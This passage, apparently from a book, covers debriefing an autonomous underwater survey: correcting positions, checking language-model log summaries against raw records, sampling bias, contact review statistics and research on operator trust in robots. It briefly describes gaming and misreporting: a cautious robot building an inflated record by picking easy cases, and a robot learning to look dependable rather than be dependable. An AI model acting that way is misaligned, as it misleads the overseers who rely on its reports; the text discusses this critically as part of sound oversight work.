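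Positions need a similar correction. The vehicle dived at hour 289 with a fresh satellite fix. Suppose that when it surfaced at hour 312, a new fix put it 300 metres from its own estimate. If the error grew steadily over the 23 hours, contact 614, recorded 20 hours into the dive, is about 260 metres from its listed position. But if the error came from a current that started only in the last two hours, the listed position is nearly right. The team has to use measurements of the current to judge which is more likely, since a cable route that passes 100 metres from the boulder's listed position might run into the boulder itself.

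The overlap between sonar strips provides another check. With a 20 per cent overlap, about a quarter of the mapped ground appears in two strips, so roughly a quarter of the objects have two records made a few hours apart. If the pairs are consistently 40 metres apart, the track still needs work. If the vehicle labelled an object a boulder on one pass and wreckage on the next, a person should look at it. (The count of 1,000 contacts assumes that the software has merged such pairs. If merging fails, one boulder appears on the chart as two.)

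The team also has to check whether the vehicle completed what it logged as complete. During NASA's Haughton tests, monitoring software measured the time spent on each task once from the program carrying out the plan and once from the programs running the wheels and instruments. Fong and colleagues had more confidence in a task when the two times agreed. On the survey, the mission log might list five hours for a line when the sonar worked for only three. *Measuring Robot Performance in Real-Time for NASA Robotic Recon Operations* (Schreckenghost, Fong and colleagues, 2009) describes software that calculates such measures for the debrief after a shift as well as for live supervision, so the team need not start with raw logs.

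### Log summaries written by language models

A program that writes one line a second produces about 1.8 million lines in 504 hours. Nobody will read them all, so people may be tempted to have a language model summarise them.

Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, of NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in Italy, propose this kind of use in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026). They write that much of the effort in sea trials goes into working out what state a vehicle is in and why. Many faults are ambiguous rather than catastrophic. For example, an instrument's software may restart, the acoustic link may get worse, and the sensor that measures speed over the seabed may lose the bottom now and then. Each problem might be manageable by itself, but together they can make the vehicle's navigation doubtful, and the operator has to work out which came first. A model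 with access to the logs and alarms could write a short chronology, pick out the important changes and rank the likely causes.

They would give the model no control over the vehicle. They consider operator support and post-mission analysis its strongest near-term use because people can review the output. They also acknowledge that language models produce invented facts and contradictions, and handle cause and time poorly. These weaknesses matter a lot for a chronology, which consists mostly of claims about cause and time.

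Celi and colleagues argue from experience and report no tests. The planning experiments described earlier don't show how well a model would explain a mission, though Grimaldi and colleagues' results suggest that a structured database would help.

A summary is only useful in a debrief if somebody can trace it to the raw records. Suppose a model summarizes the battery fault on day nine as "The vehicle slowed down because weed had fouled its propeller." The speed record shows that the vehicle slowed down, but the log lists weed only as a suspected cause and notes that running the propeller backwards didn't help. An engineer who took the suspicion as fact might clean the propeller and send the vehicle out again with a faulty circuit.

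The team could guard against this by dividing the work:

1. Ordinary software extracts events from the logs and gives each one a number, a time and a type, such as measurement, suspected cause or decision.
2. The model writes the summary and attaches event numbers to every sentence.
3. Ordinary software rejects any event number that doesn't exist and recalculates every figure.
4. The software lists all faults and departures from the order that the summary left out.
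5. A person opens the records behind any sentence that could change the chart, the repairs or the next order.

The fifth step is necessary because the third can't show that an event supports the sentence attached to it. The fourth is easy to forget because there is nothing to click on when something has been left out. In the Haughton tests, scientists could open the original data by clicking icons on a map, with different icons for different instruments. The ground-penetrating radar had no icons because it recorded along lines rather than at points, so someone who relied on the icons alone would have missed its data.

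Celi and colleagues suggest testing such a system by measuring diagnosis time, operator workload and the quality of the decision support. Time alone would be a bad measure because a persuasive wrong answer also ends the search quickly. A survey team could take 20 old faults with known causes, have engineers diagnose half with summaries and half without, and count the wrong diagnoses as well as the hours.

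### How the robot's choices bias the data

People can draw a false conclusion about the seabed even from an accurate log of a vehicle that was working properly. In adaptive sampling, a robot uses what it has found so far to decide where to look next. This often makes good use of limited time, but the data describe the places the robot chose, not the whole area.

Suppose that, on a different survey, the area again has 80 strips, of which 20 are stony and 60 are sandy. There are 14 wrecks and lost anchors on the stony strips and six on the sandy ones. The vehicle has time for only 40 strips. It finds more objects on stony ground, so it covers all 20 stony strips and a random 20 of the sandy ones. If it misses nothing on those strips, it should find about 14 objects on stone and two on sand, or 16 in 40 strips. A team that simply doubled that number would estimate 32 objects in the whole area,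 although there are only 20.

The team can correct the estimate if it knows how likely the vehicle was to visit each strip. It divides each find by that probability and adds up the results:

estimated total = Σ 1/πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the chance that the vehicle would survey the strip where it found object i. This chance was 1 for every stony strip and 1/3 for every sandy strip, so the estimate is 14 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 20.

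The correction fails if the vehicle did not choose the sandy strips at random. If it chose those nearest the stones to save energy, they might contain more debris than the rest. The correction also fails if the vehicle had no chance of visiting some part of the area, because weighting cannot make up for ground that could never have been chosen. A team that wants an estimate for the whole area should therefore write the mission order to reserve some time for randomly chosen strips, and the vehicle should log the rule behind every choice. A team that only wants a safe route through the corridor may not need the estimate.

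Second looks cause a similar problem. If the vehicle revisits only the contacts it finds doubtful, the error rate on those contacts doesn't apply to the ones it classified confidently. It may also find more small objects where it stayed longer, which can make a patch of seabed look unusually cluttered, so the team needs to compare finds per hour of looking as well as finds per strip. The rocks that the AEGIS software picks for the Perseverance rover to measure may likewise differ from the ground in general, because they were chosen for meeting its criteria.

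The vehicle therefore has to report which areas it did not survey. In the earlier example, a strong current forced it to drop 13 lines, which left a gap in the data. Charting software can fill such a gap by drawing a smooth surface between the strips on either side, so the finished chart may show a flat seabed where the vehicle collected no data.

A blank can also mean that the vehicle looked but had little chance of seeing anything. If p is the chance, before the survey, that a strip contains a wreck, and d is the chance that the sonar would detect it, then the chance that a wreck is there after the sonar has found nothing is

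p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 10 per cent, identical blanks on the chart can have very different meanings:

| What happened on the strip | Chance that the sonar would detect a wreck | Chance that a wreck is there after all |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle never surveyed it | 0% | 10% |
| The vehicle surveyed it with noisy sonar | 50% | 5% |
| The vehicle surveyed it in good conditions | 90% | 1% |

If all 20 corridor strips were blank, the team should expect two undiscovered wrecks in the first case and about 0.2 in the last. The vehicle should therefore save its findings with a coverage map that shows the ground it missed, the sonar quality elsewhere and the reason for each gap. Without this map, the team would have to rebuild it from the track and the sonar recordings.

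### Checking 1,000 contacts

The most thorough way to check the vehicle's findings is to watch its sonar recordings. At four times normal speed, 504 hours of sonar take 126 hours to view, which is nearly 16 eight-hour days for one person without breaks. Only 400 of the 504 hours were recorded on the planned survey lines, and watching only those would take 100 hours.

The alternative is to start from the vehicle's list of contacts. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 are real targets, meaning wrecks, anchors or other objects that could damage a cable, and that the other 980 are boulders and other harmless things. The classifier finds 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

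- It flags 18 of the 20 real targets and misses two.
- It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless contacts.
- The team gets 67 flagged contacts, of which 27 per cent are real.
- The other 933 contacts go into the rejected pile, and the two missed targets are among them.

Reviewing the 67 contacts at three minutes each takes less than three and a half hours and removes the false alarms. But it can't find the two misses, which matter more if somebody lays a cable across one of them.

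A common way to look for misses is to check a random sample of the rejected contacts. If the team checks 100 of the 933, the chance of including at least one of the two is

1 − (833/933 × 832/932) ≈ 20%

So there is about an 80 per cent chance that the sample contains neither. The team has to check 274 contacts for a better than even chance of catching one. A 95 per cent chance requires checking 724, which is so many that the team might as well check them all.

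The sample is much better at revealing a serious breakdown. If a sonar fault had put 50 real targets into the rejected pile, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. But even a sample with no misses is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with as many as 26 missed targets in the pile. In that case the classifier, which found 18, would have found only about 41 per cent of the real targets instead of the expected 90.

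| Check | Hours for one person | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| The 67 flagged contacts | 3.4 | False alarms |
| The flagged contacts and 100 random rejects | 8.4 | Also a serious breakdown, and perhaps one of the two misses |
| The flagged contacts and all rejects in the cable corridor | About 15 | Also any miss in the corridor |
| All 1,000 contacts | 50 | Any misclassified contact |
| All the sonar, at four times speed | 126 | Also objects that the vehicle never listed as contacts |

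For a team choosing a cable route, the option in the third row is probably the best use of effort. The corridor covers a quarter of the lines, so it should contain about 233 of the rejected contacts if they are spread evenly. There is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the two misses lies there. A missed anchor elsewhere leaves an error in the chart but does not harm the cable, as long as the route stays in the corridor. If the route moves, the team has to check the rejected contacts along the new route too.

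The team can also use the classifier's scores to choose which rejects to check. If the real targets among the rejects tend to score just below the threshold, checking the 100 nearest to it will catch more misses than checking 100 at random. But this won't catch a target that scored far below the threshold because the classifier mistook it for a boulder. The team should check a random sample as well, because only that gives a fair estimate of the overall miss rate.

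None of these checks on contacts will reveal an object that the vehicle's detector missed entirely. The team can look for such objects by watching a few hours of raw sonar, chosen at random.

### Errors that reviewers make

The figures above assume that a reviewer recognises every missed target they see, but experiments on visual search suggest that people often overlook rare ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Real targets are rarer still in the rejected pile, at about one in 466. If the reviewer overlooks 30 per cent of them, the chance that a sample of 100 reveals a missed target falls from 20 per cent to about 14.

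The team can measure how often reviewers miss wrecks by mixing sonar pictures of known wrecks into the pile without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers recognise 14 of 20, they are probably also overlooking some of the real wrecks that the vehicle missed. Adding known wrecks also makes targets less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert.

Reviewers may also accept the machine's findings too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed some of its wrong recommendations even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted them. A sonar reviewer who sees "boulder, 80 per cent" beside a shadowy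 shape is in a similar position. Hiding the vehicle's label until the reviewer has written down their own is a sensible precaution, though the experiment did not test this.

The team also starts its debrief with a poor understanding of the mission. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who used an expert system for a navigation task until the system failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure, which the researchers attributed mostly to people receiving information passively instead of working on the problem themselves. These volunteers were present throughout the task, while the survey team had only 21 short reports. The team doesn't have to take over a failing vehicle, so slow decisions do less harm, but it can easily form a neat explanation from those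 reports and then interpret the full log to fit it.

One way to reduce this is to have the people who will use the findings help with the analysis. *Robotic Recon for Human Exploration*, by Deans, Fong and colleagues, describes a NASA test in November 2008 in which a volunteer explored a site after a robot had scouted it. The volunteer said the work would have gone much less efficiently if they had not been part of the science team beforehand. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the laboratory result on passive information.

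### What has happened since launch

The vehicle surveyed the first strips on day one and the last on day 20, so the finished chart does not show the seabed at a single moment. If a storm moved sand across the corridor on day 18, the earlier strips show the seabed before the storm and the later ones show it afterwards. A sudden step in depth between two strips may be a real slope, a navigation error or the effect of the storm, and the team needs the date of each strip to tell which.

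Circumstances ashore also change during the mission. A ship may have reported losing a container, or a neighbouring institute may have published its own survey. The cable company may have moved its preferred landing point, so that the 20 lines worth 10 points each no longer cover the most important ground. The duty officers know about some of these events, so their log should go into the debrief with the vehicle's.

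A new report that disagrees with the chart isn't automatically right. If a fishing boat snags its net where the vehicle recorded clean sand, the obstruction may have arrived after the vehicle's visit, or the vehicle may have missed it. Checking the quality of the sonar data at that spot might settle the question without another trip.

People can also lose track of why they wanted the data. The robot visited Haughton a year after the geologists, and the team directing it knew the first location only from field notes, briefings and general reading. The scientists wanted to see rock layers in the surrounding ridges and buttes. The team misunderstood and looked for layers in the ground under the robot, having it stop every two metres to take close-up pictures and chemical readings. Nobody noticed for several hours. Fong and colleagues say the data were still very informative, but their main lesson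 was that the people in the field have to pass on their knowledge properly to whoever continues the work.

### NASA's 2009 reconnaissance experiment

Even accurate, well-checked findings can be useless if nobody changes a plan because of them. Apollo 17 shows the value of a finding that arrives in time to change the plan. The astronaut Harrison Schmitt discovered orange volcanic glass at Shorty Crater, but his life-support supplies limited how long he could stay. Deans and colleagues point out that if a robot had found the glass first, the planners could have shortened the earlier stops and given him more time at the crater.

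NASA tested this idea in 2009 at Black Point Lava Flow, 65 kilometres north of Flagstaff, Arizona. The dates in Fong, in *Human-robot teaming for space exploration*, show how the work was divided:

| Dates | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 March to 1 June | Scientists plan crew routes from satellite images and a geological map |
| 14 to 26 June | A rover called K10 scouts the area |
| 1 July to 15 August | Scientists study its images and terrain models and revise the routes |
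| 29 August to 3 September | Two-person crews drive the routes in a prototype Moon vehicle |

The robot worked for 52 hours and returned 8.5 gigabytes of data, including 39 laser scans, 75 panoramas and 95 close-up images of the ground. Each pixel in the close-ups covered 0.055 millimetres of ground, compared with 60 centimetres in the best earlier satellite pictures. The replanning period lasted 46 days, though people presumably weren't working on it all the time. In smaller tests before the experiment, Deans and colleagues had found that the science team's analysis and planning was the slowest part of robotic scouting.

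The experiment had two crews and two regions, west and north. Each crew drove the original route in one region and the revised route in the other, so neither crew covered the same region twice. If one crew was better, it raised the results for one original route and one revised route, so its advantage cancelled out in the overall comparison. But the crews drove only four routes, so one bad day could have hidden a real benefit or created a false one.

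Fong reports that the original plan for the western region was like an Apollo route, with one visit to each site and rapid coverage of the area. The revised plan was very different. It let the crew change course during the drive, because people already knew more about what they would find. Fong adds that the scouting reduced scientific uncertainty and helped people rank their targets. The findings clearly changed the plan, but it is harder to say how much they improved the fieldwork, because Fong gives no figure for how much more the crews achieved.

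There is no figure partly because the benefit is hard to measure. In *Robotics desert test provides NASA with new set of wheels for moon* (ASU News), Kip Hodges, who led the robot's science work, says he is extremely pleased with the exercise but still waiting for the final results. Deans and colleagues had warned beforehand that simple counts, such as samples collected or minutes spent outside, would miss the important difference. A crew that knows where to look might collect fewer samples and learn more. They thought it might be possible to compare the quality of the maps crews produced with and without the robot's data.

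In *Robotic Recon for Human Exploration*, Bualat, Abercromby and colleagues (2011) conclude from a series of such tests that scouting can improve crews' preparation, awareness and productivity. They found it particularly helpful when a plan contained important unknowns that the robot could settle, such as whether the crew could reach a target. The survey team could apply this by listing, before launch, the findings that would make it move the cable. If no likely result would change the route, the team should question why it is sending the vehicle.

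The experiment tested how people use a robot's findings more than it tested delegation. According to *Assessment of Robotic Recon for Human Exploration of the Moon*, the ground team teleoperated the rover, so the scientists had followed its work from the start. A team whose robot has been out of sight for weeks would probably need more time to understand the data.

### Surfside and the work after the flight

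The scientists at Black Point had weeks to study the data, but rescuers at the collapsed building in Surfside in 2021 needed results during the search. Squads from several agencies made about 600 drone flights there, working around the clock. Murphy judged processing and sharing the data harder than flying, but doesn't compare the hours spent on each, so we can't tell from the account how large the difference was.

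The squads' choice of drones supports the same view. They chose their own equipment, and nobody used an American model with the most advanced automatic obstacle avoidance. They preferred drones that were reliable, easy to carry and recharge, suitable for many jobs and cheap enough to lose. According to Murphy, the more advanced model improved one capability without improving the whole system. Better obstacle avoidance would have made some flights easier, but somebody would still have had to turn the pictures into maps.

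The survey team faces the same problem with fewer people. A faster vehicle would shorten the time at sea but leave just as much seabed to review. If the cable company must choose its route within ten working days of the recovery, one reviewer has 80 hours, which is too little to view all the sonar even once. It is enough to check the flagged contacts and the corridor, which takes about 15 hours, and then correct positions and investigate doubtful cases. The team should therefore book the reviewers before launch and agree with the company on a file format its route planners can open. The chart should show which objects people have confirmed, which have only the vehicle's label, and which ground nobody has surveyed. Otherwise the company may route the cable through unsurveyed ground because it looks the clearest on the chart.

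## How operators come to trust these robots, and whether trust decides adoption

After the debrief, the survey team knows how often the vehicle's classifications were right and has to decide whether to send the vehicle again and how much to let it do unchecked. Both decisions depend partly on how much the operators trust it. Several experiments have studied how people come to trust a robot, but they used simulated robots and sessions of half an hour or less.

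### What people judge before they delegate

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who hand a task to a robot consider what it is trying to do as well as its ability. They recruited 400 people online for a 30-minute survey built around a simulated drone. In each round, participants either let the drone choose which of two places to go to or gave up points to steer it themselves. Half the participants believed a robot was choosing and half believed another player was, but the same software chose for both groups.

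The drone had four versions, which combined high or low ability with risk-seeking or cautious behaviour. The high-ability versions always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66 per cent of the time in thunderstorms. The low-ability versions succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain. Participants saw the results of five search missions. They then decided whether to delegate mapping and firefighting missions, but did not see the results of those.

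Among the 200 people who thought they had a robot, every extra 10 points of judged ability (out of 100) went with about 4 more points of trust. The decision to delegate was less simple. Converted into odds, the results of Xie and colleagues mean that 10 extra points of judged ability raised the odds of delegating by about 10 per cent. The effect of the drone's apparent boldness depended on the participant. Among people who would have chosen the safer place themselves, 10 extra points of boldness cut the odds by about 16 per cent, and among people who preferred the riskier place they raised the odds by about 24 per cent. (In the mapping rounds, the preference was for accuracy over coverage.)

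Trust ratings alone predicted these decisions less well than trust, ability and intention together. The researchers compared their statistical models using AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. Using only the trust rating made the score 82 points worse, and a gap of 10 is usually considered large. Leaving out intention worsened it by 84 points, and leaving out ability by 39. So a survey team that hesitates to let its vehicle drop lines may be confident in its competence but doubt that the points in the order match what the team wants, which another month of fault-free running would not settle.

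When the drone was weak but cautious, 32.5 per cent of participants with a "robot" mistook it for a highly capable one, as did 62.5 per cent of those who believed another person was choosing. Xie and colleagues suggest that the cautious drone succeeded more often because it picked easier jobs. An AUV that classified only the clearest echoes and marked the rest as doubtful would similarly build up an excellent record, so a team reading that record needs to know how hard the cases were.

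People who thought they had a human partner reported more trust than the others, but they did not delegate significantly more often. Trust and reliance can differ, which is a reason to be careful with any study that measures only one of them.

### Early control and higher stakes

Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) tested whether operators trust a robot more later if they begin by letting it lead. They recruited 25 people on a university campus. Each participant had three minutes to deal with an emergency on an oil rig, working with a robot assistant, a talking head that passed orders to a team of simulated robots. Participants did this twice. In one version the assistant proposed each step and the participant agreed to it, and in the other the participant chose which robots to send and where. A hidden experimenter helped to run the assistant.

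The amount of control made no significant difference overall. The researchers then split the participants by which version they had met first, and found a difference on one of the questionnaire's 14 items. People who had begun by letting the assistant lead expected it to make errors a median of 10 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people who had begun in charge. Hastie and colleagues conclude that handing over control early leads to higher trust, but one item is weak evidence for this. If the 14 items were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 51 per cent. Questionnaire items are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but the result is still best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

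Most participants in laboratory studies have little to lose, so Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, put money at risk. Thirty people each received $50 and stood to lose either $10 or $40 of it if they scored too low in a seven-minute air-defence game. Each controlled four drones and guarded one zone, while a software partner with four more drones guarded the next. Participants with $40 at risk entered the partner's zone more often, and fewer enemies got through, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and so give themselves needless work. The text gives no effect sizes.

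Whether participants relied too little on the partner depends on how often it succeeded. Destroying a "red" enemy in the partner's zone earned the participant 30 points. Leaving it earned 50 if the partner destroyed it and lost 30 if it got through. If q is the partner's chance of success, leaving the enemy is worth 50q − 30(1 − q) points on average, which equals 30 when q is 0.75. Stepping in was therefore a mistake if the partner succeeded more than three times in four. The lesser "orange" enemies give the same threshold. Both calculations assume that the participant would not have missed and had nothing better to do. Shaw does not report the partner's success rate, but more enemies got through in its zone than in the participants' own, so some of the extra caution may have been sensible.

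In another of Shaw's experiments, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or hostile. For some students, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time and the other three were always right. Students who received neither accuracy figures nor feedback trusted all four about equally, so the unreliable drone reduced their trust in the others. Students who received both rated the drones more accurately but performed little better. A survey team could make the same error with a single vehicle, for instance by doubting its depth-keeping because the vehicle mistook an anchor for a rock.

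### What minutes can show about weeks

| Study | People | Time with the system | Results they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 400 | 30-minute survey | Five search missions |
| Hastie and colleagues | 25 | Two emergencies, three minutes each at most | Two |
| Shaw, on stakes | 30 | Seven minutes | One continuous game |
| The invented survey | One team | 504 hours | One mission, with 21 short reports |

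The survey lasts about a thousand times as long as the longest of these sessions, but its slower feedback may matter more. Xie's participants saw five complete results within half an hour, while the survey team would need 15 weeks at sea to see five.

Unlike a season at sea, a short experiment can assign people at random to a bold drone or a cautious one, and so show that the drone's behaviour caused the difference in what they thought of it. The finding that people consider both ability and intention probably also holds for those who plan long missions, since nothing in it depends on the experiment lasting half an hour. But a three-minute emergency can't show whether a first impression lasts until the fourth mission, when half the original watch officers may have moved on.

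Laboratory experiments also leave out long silences. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that comes closest. Its 22 participants each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres, and in one condition the experimenters cut communication. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help and that a real gas leak would have been fatal, adding, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." That silence was unexpected, whereas the survey team has agreed to 23 hours of silence a day. Expected silence may not harm trust at all until the vehicle misses a communication window.

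Experienced operators may also behave differently from volunteers. The two experts in the Subterranean Challenge study trusted their robots more after watching them work alone, though each session also lasted only half an hour. None of these experiments followed the same people through several missions of days or weeks, which is the evidence a survey team would most want.

### The case that trust governs adoption

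Military advisers have made the strongest claims about the importance of trust. In 2012 the Defense Science Board listed operators' lack of trust among the barriers to wider use of uncrewed systems. That October, the Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) described trust between people and machines as "probably the single most important aspect" of the change it proposed. By 2016 the Defense Science Board was predicting that, without trust, the military would adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions that could not be done any other way.

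Whoever decides to send the robot will answer for the result. If they cannot watch it, they have to rely on what they expect it to do, and if they expect trouble they will send a crewed ship or nobody. The Board's 2016 report gives several reasons they may have to expect trouble. The robot may sense the world differently from its operators, and may not recognise when it has left the conditions it was designed for. It may also be pursuing a different goal. The Board points to airliner accidents of the 1990s in which, for example, the crew was trying to continue an approach while the flight computer was trying to climb away.

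The best evidence for this account is the Board's 2012 finding that the services were making too little use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, following waypoints, and returning to base when the link failed. The Board also described military leaders who heard "autonomy" and imagined computers taking uncontrolled action. Mistrust is a plausible explanation for why people would avoid functions that work. But the Board also reported that their use varied by aircraft type, which could equally reflect what each programme had bought.

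Captain James L. Clark, who commands a naval special warfare task force, made the same argument at a conference in May 2026. He said that warriors had spent thousands of years learning to trust each other, and that the military now needed to build trust "all the way down to the operator level" (Camargos Pereira, 2026, *Obstacles remain regarding broader use of UUVs by U.S. military*).

All of this is informed opinion. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's panel met more than 80 experts in about four months, and the Board drew on briefings from military programmes and industry. These people notice real problems, but we can't tell from their testimony how many more robots would go to sea if trust rose by a given amount. The experiments measure trust and delegation, but only in individuals playing games, and navies don't base their purchasing decisions on those games.

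### Six other explanations

The same sources contain a good deal of support for other explanations of why operators don't use these robots. The simplest is that the robots are not reliable enough. The Naval Research Advisory Committee observes that operators will be reluctant to use a system if they doubt it will last a whole deployment, and links this to maintenance and spare parts. Such doubt may be accurate. If a vehicle breaks down every fourth day, an operator has good reason not to send it, and training the operator to trust it would risk losing the vehicle.

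Others may not know what the robot is for, and a commander with no task for a robot doesn't have to decide whether to trust it. Camargos Pereira suggests that the Pentagon may need to define more closely which missions underwater vehicles should do. In 2012 the Committee found that developers were still pushing the technology more than users were asking for it, and that different parts of the Navy expected different things of it.

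Procurement can keep a robot from people who want it. The Defense Science Board noted that the usual milestones for buying equipment focus on hardware, while autonomy depends mostly on software. Captain Clark made a similar point at the conference where he spoke of trust, admitting that "we screwed up" by buying uncrewed systems the way the military buys ships and boats.

Staffing is a less obvious obstacle, because people expect uncrewed machines to need fewer people. The Committee recalls that the US Air Force was unprepared for how many staff its Predator squadrons needed in wartime. A survey company with nobody free to review 1,000 contacts has a reason to keep its AUV ashore, even if the vehicle classifies them well.

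Legal uncertainty can also prevent adoption, because owners will not launch a vehicle they cannot insure. In 2012 the Committee found no agreed international status for uncrewed military vessels, so it was unclear who could salvage one or whether it had a warship's immunity. Discussions about how the collision rules should apply to uncrewed vessels had only just begun, and small ones counted as debris. Oil and gas companies were already using such vehicles and were working out definitions and standards so that they could insure them and establish who was liable for a failure. The position on some of these questions has since changed.

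Finally, the robot may fit badly into the work. The Committee's example is Knifefish, an underwater vehicle that maps the seabed for mines. It had to bring its sonar data back to the ship, where people reviewed the data to identify mines. This review was the slowest step.

Trust still plays a narrower role in the Knifefish case. A crew needs only modest trust to adopt the vehicle for collecting data, but far more to let it decide what is a mine. If the crew trusted it to make that decision, the vehicle could report its conclusions over a low-bandwidth link and keep searching.

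The argument is hard to settle partly because "trust" can be defined broadly enough to include all the competing explanations. The Board's 2012 report describes poor design, complicated software and badly understood trade-offs, then sums up the result for commanders and operators as a lack of trust. In 2016 the Board added designers, testers, lawmakers and the public to the people whose trust matters. If every reason for not using a robot is a form of distrust, then trust governs adoption by definition, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. If "trust" keeps its narrower meaning, the claim can be tested and may prove false.

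An organisation could run a simple version of that test itself. Each time a robot stays on deck when it could have gone, somebody writes down why and asks what would have changed the decision:

| Main obstacle | What the log would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A ready vehicle with a good record stays on deck, and a crewed ship does the job | Evidence and practice with that vehicle |
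| Reliability | Repairs, cancelled dives and early recoveries | Better parts, more spares |
| Mission | No request that suits the robot | A user with a defined need |
| Procurement | Crews ask for vehicles or software that have not arrived | Different contracts |
| Staffing | Nobody to launch it or review its data | People, or fewer findings to review |
| Law and insurance | Refused permits or cover | Agreed rules and liability |
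| Fit | The results arrive too late or in a form nobody uses | A change to the surrounding work |

### Military drones and the Orca

America's military drones are a useful test of whether adoption depends on trust, because the armed forces adopted so many of them. The Board's 2016 report counts more than 11,000 uncrewed aircraft, or 40 per cent of all military aircraft, with spending of almost $3 billion that year. The 2012 report suggests that the military did not build trust first. Wars created an urgent need, so it skipped formal testing and rushed the machines into service without enough training, and troops often learned to use them in combat. Afterwards, the Board still listed operators' lack of trust as a problem.

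So a pressing need can bring adoption without much trust. But those who think trust decides adoption can fairly reply that most of these aircraft were never left unsupervised. The Naval Research Advisory Committee found that even those able to take off, land and navigate by themselves needed near-constant supervision during the mission. The services had adopted the aircraft without delegating much to them. On this evidence, trust seems to have had more to do with how much authority people gave the machines than with how many they bought.

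Ocean gliders do work alone. The Committee found more autonomy in them and some other underwater vehicles than in anything else it examined, and expected that one operator would soon be able to look after ten gliders. It attributed this autonomy to the severe limits on communication under water, which means people delegated because they had no practical way to supervise. The Board's exception for missions that nobody could do otherwise covers much of what long-range underwater vehicles are for. Gliders also have simple tasks and losing one is bearable, so their use is weak evidence of whether a team would let a larger vehicle choose its own goals.

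That larger vehicle is the Orca, the US Navy's biggest AUV. Boeing and the shipbuilder HII based it on an earlier Boeing design, the Echo Voyager. Camargos Pereira lists long-range reconnaissance, minelaying and seabed warfare among the missions it was designed for, and includes it among the vehicles that the US military operated in May 2026, but a vehicle can be in the inventory without being used regularly on real missions.

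A fair test of whether trust decides the Orca's adoption would require its delivery record, because crews cannot refuse to rely on a vehicle they have not received. It would also require data on how often commanders could have sent an Orca, how often they did, and what they did instead. Captain Clark's admission about procurement covers uncrewed systems in general, so it cannot settle the question for the Orca.

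### Should anyone try to raise trust?

People who agree that trust matters still disagree about what to do about it, and some want to increase it. Hastie and colleagues note that people tend to trust remote robots less than nearby ones, so they propose a sociable robot as a go-between. A robot's face can show uncertainty, and friendly conversation may help a supervisor feel at ease. The danger is that the supervisor will feel more at ease than the machine's reliability justifies.

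In another of Shaw's experiments, sixty people defended ships from missiles with a partner they believed to be a person or a machine. Those told to treat the partner as a teammate reported more trust than those told to treat it as a tool, and gave higher ratings on five of nine other measures, but they performed no better.

Matching trust to a robot's reliability is a safer aim. The Defense Science Board warned in 2016 that people misuse these systems when they trust them too much as well as too little. But operators need checked results to judge reliability, and long missions produce few of them. The survey team gets one return every three weeks, while a factory operator can adjust to a machine after hundreds of cycles in a shift.

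Trust repair means restoring trust after a robot fails. In the research that Webb and Hunt summarise, apologies work better soon after the failure, explanations work less well when the failure was serious, and no method is clearly best. A submerged vehicle is unlikely to be able to apologise promptly. More importantly, restoring trust before the fault is fixed makes matters worse. A team whose vehicle has labelled an anchor as a boulder should trust it less for that job until somebody has found the cause.

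Webb and Hunt argue that all these aims are parts of a larger one, which they call trust satisficing. It means keeping trust good enough for the situation instead of as high as possible. A robot mapping an empty building, for example, needs less trust than one flying near civilians. The team can build or repair trust when there is too little, or dampen it with a warning about the robot's limits when there is too much. They can also reduce the amount of trust required by giving people more control, such as by having someone steer through the difficult part.

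The proposed process is a continuous loop in which the team, or the robots themselves, would estimate trust from signs such as how often people intervene, where they look and whether they move in step with the robot, and then choose a response. Each robot would keep one estimate of how far it could trust its teammates and another of how far they trusted it. In the experiment with 22 people, changes in reported trust correlated with how closely participants moved in step with the robot they used most.

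Hardly any of those signs exist when the robot is 200 metres down and its operator is asleep ashore, and nobody can take the controls for the hard part. The idea works better in the planning stage, where Webb and Hunt would have the team agree in advance when a robot should have less freedom. The survey order could let the vehicle label boulders alone on sandy ground but send every contact from stony ground to the team. Giving robots the job of managing people's trust in them is also risky, because a robot that responds to falling trust could learn to look dependable instead of becoming dependable, which is harder.

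Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2023) simulated a related idea, a "ladder of trust" on which teammates move up or down. Under this scheme, a job might go to the second-best teammate if the others did not trust the best one enough. Four software agents with different roles explored a maze, collecting tokens and freeing each other from traps, and their trust scores rose and fell in line with the ladder's assumptions. No people took part, so the simulation shows that the scheme can run but does not show whether it would help a human team.

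The most radical answer is to design the interdependence between person and machine instead of trust, as Johnson and Bradshaw, whose work on coactive design came up earlier, would have engineers do. Shaw acknowledges that some researchers doubt trust is worth studying in this way at all. Engineers cannot make an operator trust a machine, but they can decide what each party is able to see, predict and change about the other's work. Baber and colleagues use a version of Johnson and Bradshaw's method that grades every performer on every function. From highest to lowest, the grades mean that the performer can do the job without help, can do it but not with complete reliability, needs support, or cannot do it. A parallel set of grades records who could support whom.

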